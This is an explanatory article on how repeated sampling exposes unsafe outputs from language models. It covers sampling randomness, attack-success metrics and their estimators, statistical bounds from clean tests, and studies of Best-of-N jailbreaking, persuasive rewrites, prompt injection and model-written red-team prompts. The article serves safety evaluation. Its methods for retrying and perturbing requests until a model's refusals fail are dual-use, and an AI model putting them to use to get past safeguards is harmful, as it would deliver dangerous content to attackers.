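# Repeated sampling and the automated search for unsafe AI outputs

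## Why one refusal does not show that a model is safe

Repeated sampling tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending it the same request many times and examining every output. Safety researchers and attackers both do this because models trained to refuse harmful requests usually, but not always, refuse them. Much of the work is automated, with one program writing or varying the prompts and another flagging the model's unsafe answers.

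In a small experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests from a public test set, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. They kept the software's default randomness setting. With one output per request, none of their three automated graders found a harmful answer. With 100 outputs per request, the strictest grader found at least one harmful answer to 25 of the 50 requests. The researchers' own informal reading put the share at about 42%. Llama 2 is now old, but later models show the same inconsistency.

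### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and randomly draws the next token. Each step depends on the tokens already drawn. A request therefore has a distribution of possible outputs, and the user sees one draw from it.

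Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Software divides each score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can begin its response to a harmful request in only two ways: with a refusal, which has a score of 5, or with an answer, which has a score of 1. The model will begin with the answer in about one output in 56 at temperature 1, and about one in 3,000 at temperature 0.5. Real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens, but the unlikely opening still has some probability, and once the model samples it, the rest of the output tends to continue the answer. Each new conversation also starts without any record of the previous refusal, so repeated tries do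 not make the model more likely to refuse.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a model often gives different outputs to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran each request five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical outputs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Testers can also no longer count on being able to set the temperature, and every output from a model that doesn't allow it is a random draw. According to Real Python, Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0, and the setting is missing from *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for developers. A table that a user posted on OpenAI's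 forum, titled *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept such settings either.

Larsen also measured how often randomness changes the verdict on a request. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) at each temperature. A grader labelled all 70,080 outputs as refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label over their 20 runs. The range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 alone and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0 alone. Some of these requests only varied between refusal and partial answers. If partial answers count as safe, the average share of requests with mixed labels drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. Two of the models date from 2024, but the two from 2025, Qwen 3 8B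 and Gemma 3 12B, were also inconsistent, on 27.7% and 18.4% of requests. None of the four has more than 12 billion parameters, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for the much larger models that companies deploy in late 2026.

### One attempt and many

A test of this kind has three parts. A generator, which may be a person, a program or another model, produces the prompt. The target model, which is the one being tested, produces an output. A grader, now usually a model too, labels the output safe or unsafe. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the attacker, victim and judge, and points out that chance can enter at every stage, because the prompt's wording, the target's answer and the grader's judgment of the same answer can all vary. An attempt is one pass through all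 three stages, with one prompt, one output and one verdict.

As a harmless example, a bookshop instructs its assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester picks ten novels. For each one, the generator writes a question about who committed the murder, and the grader checks the assistant's reply for the culprit's name. On the first round, the assistant declines all ten times. The tester then runs 20 attempts for each novel, 200 in all, and nine replies, spread across four of the novels, name the culprit.

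Researchers report such results as an attack success rate, or ASR. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In the bookshop example, ASR@1 was 0% on the first round, and ASR@20 was 40%. The share of all outputs that failed was 4.5%, or nine in 200. Readers easily confuse this share with ASR, and a sentence such as "the attack succeeded 40% of the time" makes that mistake more likely. The clean first round was weak evidence of safety, because even when 4.5% of replies give the ending away, ten good replies in a row are more likely than not.

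### Who chooses the number of samples

Large numbers of samples matter in three quite different situations, and in each of them someone else, or nobody, decides how large N is.

An attacker who retries chooses N directly. Feng and colleagues describe sampling until one prompt draws out a harmful response or the budget runs out, and they note that an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and run them in parallel. The attacker wants one success on one request and can discard every refusal. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made the strategy well known, using many superficially altered copies of a request against the models of that time. Money, patience and any obstacles the provider creates limit this attacker.

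In a large deployment, N is the number of requests users send. Most users mean no harm and ask once, but there are a great many of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of requests with deployed models that process billions a day. Suppose a model fails on one request in ten million. A provider handling a billion requests a day should expect about 100 failures daily, while an evaluator with 1,000 test requests has about one chance in 10,000 of seeing even one. A test set that small can miss the failure even if it mirrors real use perfectly.

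An evaluator searching for a model's worst output chooses the number of attempts, N, to represent how many a particular attacker would make. A hundred attempts may be enough to represent a bored teenager but far too few to represent a well-funded group. Automated red-teaming, the use of programs or models to find prompts that make a target model fail, can produce more prompts than a person could write. Jones and colleagues, for example, had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, write 100,000 test prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

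An attacker also concentrates attempts on one request, whereas a deployment spreads them over many requests, often with one attempt each. Jones and colleagues therefore define separate risks. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one output to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which is the per-attempt probability p for that prompt. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, so it approximates the effectiveness of the best attack among them. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets a single output. Aggregate risk can be high while worst-query risk stays low. For example, a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing will probably produce at least one failure, even though no single prompt would be worth an attacker's time.

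### Average case and worst case

A refusal rate, or an ASR@1, describes how a model responds on average, while ASR@N describes something close to the worst case, the most harmful of N outputs. Attackers call the same procedure best-of-N because the most harmful output is the one they want.

A model can comply less often while its responses become less stable. In Larsen's data, the share of outputs that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, but average stability was also lowest there. Larsen suspects that some of the drop in compliance comes from garbled text rather than better refusals. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and found that the one with altered copies did worse on a single attempt but was ahead by 15 attempts.

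Most benchmarks measure average behavior. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater, an independent researcher, distinguishes breadth (many prompts, one or a few outputs each) from depth (the same prompts, many outputs each). Adversarial testers instead adapt their prompts to whatever seems to work and concentrate on a few of them, which finds failures but doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater drew 100 outputs per prompt at each temperature and found that 5.5% failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A failure rate from repeated sampling is still an average, so to measure the worst case, the tester has to check whether any of a prompt's 100 outputs failed.

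The number of outputs a tester needs depends on whether the tester wants to know how the model usually responds or whether it ever gives an unsafe answer. Larsen recommends at least three outputs per request for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions, based on how many it takes to recover the label that Llama 3.1 8B receives most often. By that measure, a request that the model answers in one of 20 runs counts as refused. An attacker would count it as a success, and a random ten of those 20 runs would miss the answer half the time.

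A request can be counted as broken if any attempt succeeds, but other rules are possible. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers counting it as broken only if all the attempts succeed, which suits someone who wants to know whether an attack works reliably. As the number of attempts grows, the share of requests counted as broken can only rise under the "any" rule and only fall under the "all" rule. In the bookshop example, the same 200 replies lead to four novels out of ten failing under "any" and none under "all".

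### A measure borrowed from programming tests

ASR@N has the same form as an older metric called pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used pass@k to measure how well models write programs, and credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. The model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the program does what it should. One success is useful in this setting because a programmer with working tests can run all k programs and keep the one that passes.

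Safety testing uses the same arithmetic to count failures. If a model refuses ninety-nine times but gives an attacker dangerous instructions once, the attacker still has the instructions. The closer counterpart in capability testing is worst-of-n, which keeps the lowest of n scores. In *WebCompass* (2026), a test of models that build web pages, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 67.0 on a single output and 53.6 on the worst of four, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored 40.0 and 27.8. So inconsistency is not limited to refusals or small models.

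Unit tests run the program and check what it does, but that check is lost in the borrowing. A grader model has to judge from the text whether a paragraph gives real help to a poisoner.

### What the simple account assumes

In the simplest account of repeated sampling, every request has the same probability p of producing an unsafe output on each attempt, so the chance of at least one unsafe output in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This assumes that attempts are independent, requests are equally hard and the grader makes no mistakes, none of which is exactly true.

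Independence fails most clearly when nothing varies between attempts. If the generator sends identical text to a target model that always gives the same output, 1,000 attempts provide no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out more generally that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N draws are genuinely different attempts. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation, because outputs from a deployed service may share server conditions and other hidden causes, and warns that error margins based on it may be too narrow.

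The assumption that all requests are equally difficult is further from the truth. Larsen sorted the requests by topic, using keywords, and found that 89.3% of those about copyrighted text produced unstable verdicts. None of the requests about self-harm did, but there were only 15 of them. A single p for the whole set doesn't show that some requests get an unsafe answer within a few tries while others may be refused thousands of times.

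Graders err in both directions, but a search for the worst output is especially vulnerable to false alarms, because one output wrongly graded unsafe is enough to count a request as broken. The Llama 2 experiment sampled 100 outputs per request. The crudest of its three graders, which only checked whether stock refusal phrases were absent, counted all 50 requests as broken, partly because it graded incoherent text as unsafe.

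## One request sampled many times

When a tester studies only one request, differences in difficulty between requests don't matter. The simple formula for the chance of at least one unsafe output then requires only that p is fixed and the attempts are independent.

### How the chance grows

If each attempt produces an unsafe output with probability p, it is safe with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent attempts multiply, so all N attempts are safe with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one unsafe output is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

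Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the formula with p = 0.01 and 90 attempts. The chance that all 90 outputs are safe is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one unsafe output is about 60%. For a request with p = 0.001, that chance is 1.0% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000.

The figures for 10 and 100 attempts are almost exactly N times p, which is the average number of unsafe outputs in N attempts. While Np is small, a run of attempts that contains any unsafe output nearly always contains just one, so each further attempt adds about p to the chance of getting at least one. As Np grows, more runs contain several unsafe outputs, and the extra ones don't help an attacker who needs only one. With p = 0.01 and 90 attempts, Np is 0.9, but the true chance is 60%. Once N is several times larger than 1/p, the chance is close to 1 and further attempts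 hardly change it.

For small p, the formula is very nearly 1 − e^(−Np), so only the product of N and p matters. If a provider cuts p to a tenth, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much this reduction protects against an attacker depends on how many attempts they can make. Suppose new training lowers p from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of success falls from 9.6% to 1.0% for an attacker who makes ten attempts, but only from near certainty to 99.3% for one who makes 5,000.

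### Estimating the chance from stored outputs

In practice, p is unknown. A tester has M stored outputs for the request, c of them unsafe, and wants to estimate the chance that N attempts would include at least one unsafe output. Drawing N outputs and checking whether any is unsafe gives only a single yes or no per request, and another N outputs might well give the opposite answer.

Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published a better method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, for programs that pass their tests. The tester draws more outputs than needed (they drew 200 per problem to estimate results for up to 100) and then works out what share of all possible sets of N stored outputs contain at least one success:

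1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of sets that contain no successes.

With 100 stored outputs, two of them unsafe, and N = 10, a random set of ten leaves out 90 outputs. The first unsafe output is left out with probability 90/100, and if it is, the second is left out with probability 89/99. The chance of missing both is the product, 0.809, so the estimated chance that the set contains at least one unsafe output is 19.1%. Multiplying the fractions avoids computing C(100, 10), which is about 17 trillion.

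The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it averages out to the true value. This is because any ten of the 100 stored outputs are ten independent attempts, so each set of ten contains an unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. Averaging over all the sets leaves that expected value unchanged.

Putting c/M in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^N avoids the counting but gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example it gives 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, which is a little lower than the result from counting. Chen and colleagues explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing from the stored outputs with replacement, so the same output can turn up twice in a set of ten. The bias also follows from the formula, which flattens as p rises. When chance makes c/M too high, the estimate goes up by less than it goes down when c/M is too low by the same amount.

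The bias can be large when M is small. If p is 2% and a tester stores only ten outputs, the shortcut's estimate for ten attempts averages 12.3%, while the true figure is 18.3%. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even with more than five times as many stored outputs as attempts, and warned that results can seem better with more samples. In safety testing, the shortcut perversely makes a model look safer the less its developer has sampled it.

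*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the unbiased estimator to attack success as well as to problem solving. With one batch of M stored outputs, a tester can estimate the whole curve of success rate against number of samples, up to M. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues stored 10,000 outputs for each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems and used the estimator to calculate the success rate at every smaller number of samples. Estimating the success rate for more than M samples requires a model of how the curve continues. For a benchmark, the tester applies the estimator to each request separately and then averages the results, since requests differ in p.

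The 19.1% estimate is unbiased but imprecise for a single request. Two unsafe outputs in 100 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any p from about 0.2% to 7%, so the chance of at least one unsafe output in ten attempts could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Averaging over many requests removes much of this noise.

### Waiting for the first unsafe output

Some researchers report how many attempts it takes to get the first success, which is easier to relate to an attacker's costs. With a fixed p, the average is 1/p attempts. A few very long waits pull this average up, so about 63% of waits are shorter than average, and the median is roughly 0.69/p attempts. At p = 0.01, the average is 100 attempts and the median is 69.

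With stored outputs, the corresponding figure is the average position of the first unsafe output when the M outputs are randomly ordered. The c unsafe outputs divide the M − c safe ones into c + 1 stretches, all equally long on average. The first stretch therefore holds (M − c)/(c + 1) safe outputs on average, and adding one for the unsafe output that ends it gives (M + 1)/(c + 1). With two unsafe outputs in 100, the average position is 33.7.

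Finding an unsafe output in a shuffled list of 100 that contains two takes 33.7 attempts on average, well below the 50 that 1/p gives for p = 0.02. The list must produce an unsafe output by the 99th position, whereas a live model can go any number of attempts without producing one. Ahlgren (2014), in *The Probability Distribution for Draws Until First Success Without Replacement*, proves that the two averages converge as the list grows with the share of successes held fixed. With 200 unsafe outputs in a list of 10,000, the average is 49.8. Ahlgren also derives the variance, which gives a standard deviation of 23 attempts for two in 100, so the number of attempts needed varies widely from one search to the next.

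*Depth, Not Breadth* calls this measure queries-to-first-success and reports its median over the requests that had at least one success. Leaving out the others is reasonable, because the formula gives 101 for a request with no successes in 100 samples, which only reflects where the tester stopped. But an attack that quickly breaks three easy requests and fails on 97 others would then have an excellent median, so the median should be reported with the attack success rate.

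### What a clean test rules out

Testers often draw n independent outputs and find none unsafe. The natural estimate of p, the probability that an output is unsafe, is then zero, but a model with a small positive p would often produce the same result. The tester can still calculate a 95% upper bound on p, which is the value at which the chance of seeing no unsafe outputs, (1 − p)^n, equals 0.05. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 100 outputs is unsafe, the upper bound is about 3%.

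Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that when a trial produces no case of a particular side effect, regulators expect drug companies to use 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. The same review notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unseen effect than the effect really has. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero.

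Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to safety benchmarks. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, leaves room for a failure rate of 0.57%. No failures in 2,100, the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined, leaves room for 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure:

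| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A run of 520 with no failures is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss such benchmarks altogether. But the same run is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass about 19 times out of 20.

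The bound is even less reassuring when an attacker can also make many attempts. After 100 clean attempts at one request, p could be as high as 3%, and at that p an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is 95% whenever the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester, because the bound is defined as the p at which n attempts would all be clean only 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes N attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 58N clean attempts, or some 5,800 if the attacker makes 100.

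In deployment, the number of failures matters more than the chance of at least one. Suppose a provider tests 3,000 random requests from its ordinary traffic, with one output each, and finds nothing unsafe. The upper bound on the average failure rate is then 0.1%. If the service handles a million requests a day, that result is compatible with up to 1,000 unsafe outputs a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about three million clean outputs. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater calculates the expected number of failures under three definitions: harmful outputs only, then any output that isn't a refusal, then gibberish as well.

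The example assumes that the test requests resemble the traffic, which benchmark prompts usually do not. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Finding no failures on one kind of request doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate for another kind. Kaur adds that these queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

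The tester also has to count harmful responses, not just the prompts that produced them, because users receive individual responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so a reader can work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response.

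### At least one success, or success every time

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a request counts as broken only when all k attempts succeed, the chance of breaking it is p^k. When p is 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%.

The at-least-one figure is the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at least once. The all-k figure matters to an attacker who must avoid any refusal, perhaps because the provider closes accounts after a few flagged requests. A low all-k figure for an attack should not reassure the provider much, because the provider wants the model to refuse every time. The chance of k refusals in a row is (1 − p)^k, or one minus the chance of at least one success.

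The all-k measure comes from tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Agent researchers write it as pass^k to distinguish it from pass@k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) traces its unbiased estimator to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues. With c successes in M trials, the estimator is C(c, k) / C(M, k), the share of sets of k trials that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. For k = 8, pass@k is 100% because any eight trials must include a success, but the all-k estimate is 2.2% because only one of the 45 sets of eight avoids both failures.

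*AgentWorld* presents the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support that claim. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance would be 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimator would have given 0% with seven successes, 20% with nine, and 100% with ten. It is right on average but varies widely when k is close to M. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which ran 507 tasks 20 times each, uses (c/M)^k instead, because the unbiased estimator is always zero when there are fewer than k successes. Because p^k curves upward, (c/M)^k overstates the agent's all-k figure on average, whereas plugging c/M into the at-least-one formula understates that figure.

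In *The Great Pretender*, Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) brought the all-k rule to attack testing and applied it at two points. While searching for an attack prompt, they sent each candidate to the target model k times with different random seeds and kept it only if the grader labelled every output harmful. When evaluating a finished attack prompt, they called the grader k times and counted a success only if all k verdicts were "harmful". They tried k = 1, 5 and 10 at both points, using four published attacks, five open target models from 2024 and 2025 with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two graders from Meta's Llama Guard series.

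Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one at evaluation lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. Requiring ten successes during the search made up for much of this drop. Under the ten-verdict evaluation, attacks found this way had success rates 12 to 30 points higher than attacks that had needed only one success in the search. The stricter search favours prompts with a high success probability p, since a prompt that works half the time has only about one chance in 1,000 of succeeding ten times out of ten. The search as a whole still follows the at-least-one rule, because a best-of-N run could try up to 10,000 altered copies of a request and stopped at the first that passed.

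The drop at evaluation comes from randomness in the grader. When the researchers set the grader's temperature to 0, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. Only the grader had changed, so the target model's randomness can't explain the drop. With the grader at temperature 1.0, one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, against 86% at temperature 0. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures how often the grader contradicts itself about borderline outputs, not how reliably the attacks draw harmful outputs from the target. A temperature of 0 makes the grader consistent, but its verdicts may still be wrong.

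The size of the test is also unclear. Monteuuis and colleagues mention ten prompts when discussing variation between seeds, but calculate their confidence intervals for 1,000. If ten is right, each percentage is based on 50 runs, with five seeds per prompt, and the differences are much less certain than the intervals suggest. They say the target models had relatively limited safety training, and leave open whether the effects carry over to commercial models.

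## How attempts are generated and what each kind of variation gains

The formulas for repeated attempts treat the per-attempt probability p as given, but p depends on how the tester produces each attempt. A tester can send the same prompt again and rely on the model's randomness, change the wording at random, have another model write new prompts, or run a program that improves one prompt step by step. Some of these methods take very little effort and computation and others take a great deal, but the more demanding ones don't always find more unsafe outputs.

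### Sending the same prompt again

Resending the same prompt takes no skill or knowledge of the model. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often this produces unsafe outputs from four open models released from 2023 to 2025, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests from each of four public test sets and sampled at temperature 1. On average, 45% of requests produced at least one unsafe output in 16 samples. The share rose to 70% with 64 samples and about 97% with 1,024.

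Larger models can take more attempts to produce an unsafe output. On the AdvBench requests, sampling 64 outputs per request produced at least one unsafe output for 60% of requests with Qwen3-14B, but only 15% with Qwen3-32B. With 1,024 outputs per request, the figures were 99% for Qwen3-14B and 56% for Qwen3-32B.

Resampling depends entirely on the p of one wording. When that p is extremely small, the tester does better to change the prompt.

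### Random changes to the wording

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) showed how much random changes to the prompt can add to repeated sampling. The program randomly altered the spelling and capitalization of a request while keeping it readable, sent the altered copy to the target model and had a grader check the output. It repeated this with new random changes until the grader flagged an output as harmful or 10,000 copies had failed. It didn't use earlier results to choose later changes.

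The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader. They read every output it flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts were enough for 41% of requests, whereas sending each request once without changes succeeded on one of the 159 (0.6%). On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests. All the target models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current models.

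Spoken requests and pictures of text also worked, with random changes to features such as background noise or font. Pictures were less effective than typed text. With 7,200 attempts, they got unsafe answers to 56% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text.

To find out how much the changes contributed, the researchers also sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. With the same number of attempts, altered copies drew unsafe answers to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests on three leading models. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, altered copies succeeded for 24% of requests, compared with about 7% for unaltered copies.

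The researchers then repeated the attack at temperature 0. Unaltered requests gained very little from 500 tries because the outputs hardly varied, but altered copies still worked well. Compared with temperature 1, their success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, although it fell by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most of the models, changing the prompt supplied enough variation with little help from sampling, so a provider that fixed the temperature at 0 would have stopped few of these attacks.

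A prompt that succeeds often fails when the attacker sends it again. The paper's introduction gives a repeat success rate of about 20%. Its detailed results, based on 100 new outputs for each successful prompt, give rates of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio at temperature 1. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These repeat rates are low for a dependable attack but high compared with the success rate of a typical copy, partly because some requests are so easy that almost any copy works. But if a request took hundreds of attempts to break and the winning copy then works one time in five, the copies must differ widely in p. Suppose that one copy in 100 has a p of 30% and the rest never work. An attacker who sends 100 different copies has a 26% chance of success, while one who picks a copy at random and sends it 100 times has a chance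 of about 1%, because that copy probably never works.

Hughes and colleagues looked for features that the successful copies had in common and found none of any significance. But when they ranked requests by the number of attempts each took to succeed, the rankings were similar across models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. One model with an added defence called circuit breaking was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

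Random changes also combine well with other attacks. A long block of prepared text placed before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 6.3% of requests by itself. With random changes added, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests within 274 attempts each. Random changes without the block took about 6,000 attempts to reach that rate.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran the same attack on mid-sized open models, with about 10,000 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on most requests, but the success rate didn't follow the fixed power law that Hughes and colleagues had fitted to their own results. The study left out proprietary models because of the cost and the providers' terms of service.

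For leading closed models, the closest evidence comes from a study with far fewer attempts per request. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five grader models called the output harmful. Franco compared fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, with prompts that an attacker model had rewritten:

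| How the prompt varied | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises (share of attempts) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite (share of requests) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites guided by the replies (share of requests) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts each of the six attempts per request separately. Even if every success came from a different request, the disguises together would have worked on only about 1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The last row counts a whole search as one attempt, though a search could involve a few dozen prompts. About half of the successful searches succeeded in the first of three rounds of rewriting.

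The 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't be compared directly, because the first was measured with six disguises and the second, in 2024, with 10,000 randomly altered copies. A single plain request rarely worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet either. But an attacker with only a few attempts now does much better with a good rewrite than with a mechanical disguise.

Fable 5.1, the newest model in the table, is also the least robust to rewritten prompts. Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Some of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 comes from empty responses. Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that drew a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. But a single persuasive rewrite worked much less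 often on Fable 5, even when Franco counted only prompts that drew a response.

Published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show the effect of repeated attempts on recent models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some cases must be much harder than others or the attempts must be related.

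The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Opus 4.5 was tested differently, so these results don't show that the newer model was weaker.

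### Prompts written by another model

Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced automated red-teaming with a language model as the generator in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for offensiveness. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Some generators only followed a written instruction. Others learned through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more common. The reward was the classifier's score for the chatbot's answer.

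That reward depends only on success, so a repeated question gets the same reward as a new one. Once a generator finds a question that works, training tends to make that question and close variations on it more common. In the 2022 study, most of the questions from one of the most successful generators were about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A generator like this succeeds often, but a thousand of its attempts may reveal only one weakness.

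Developers can counter the repetition by changing the reward. One common method subtracts a penalty when the generator drifts too far from the way it wrote before training. Another adds a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones. To calculate the bonus, a program can count shared words and phrases or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Counting is easier, but a generator can earn that bonus by rephrasing the same idea. Comparing embeddings catches more of these rephrasings, but its accuracy depends on the model that produces the embeddings.

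A tester can also choose a varied set from the prompts a generator writes, without changing the generator. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) does this with a determinantal point process, a formula that favours sets of prompts that are both effective and unlike one another. For two equally effective prompts, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor is 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1 and 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, so the pair of near copies is about a fifth as likely to be chosen.

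Current generators often need no special training. In Franco's most successful attack, a general-purpose model read the target's replies and wrote several new prompts in each round, and a grader's scores determined which prompts the model developed further. The scores guided the search for prompts that would work on one request, but didn't change the generator.

The generator may refuse to write an attack, which makes the target look safer than it is. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the attacker model refused three times when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro and never when it was Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Each refusal used up a turn, so part of Gemini's measured resistance comes from the attacker's refusals. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each gave way in one of five conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in two, but five conversations per model are too few to rank them. Franco avoided the problem by using open models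 that other developers had modified not to refuse.

Researchers still use reinforcement learning to train generators, and now also report the generators' success over several attempts. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker model this way and allowed 100 attempts at each of 41 difficult tasks. Against Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, the best attacker in the comparison succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, and its average chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 5.1%. If every task had been equally difficult, that chance would have been about 11%, so the successes were concentrated in a few tasks.

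### Improving the prompt or drawing more outputs

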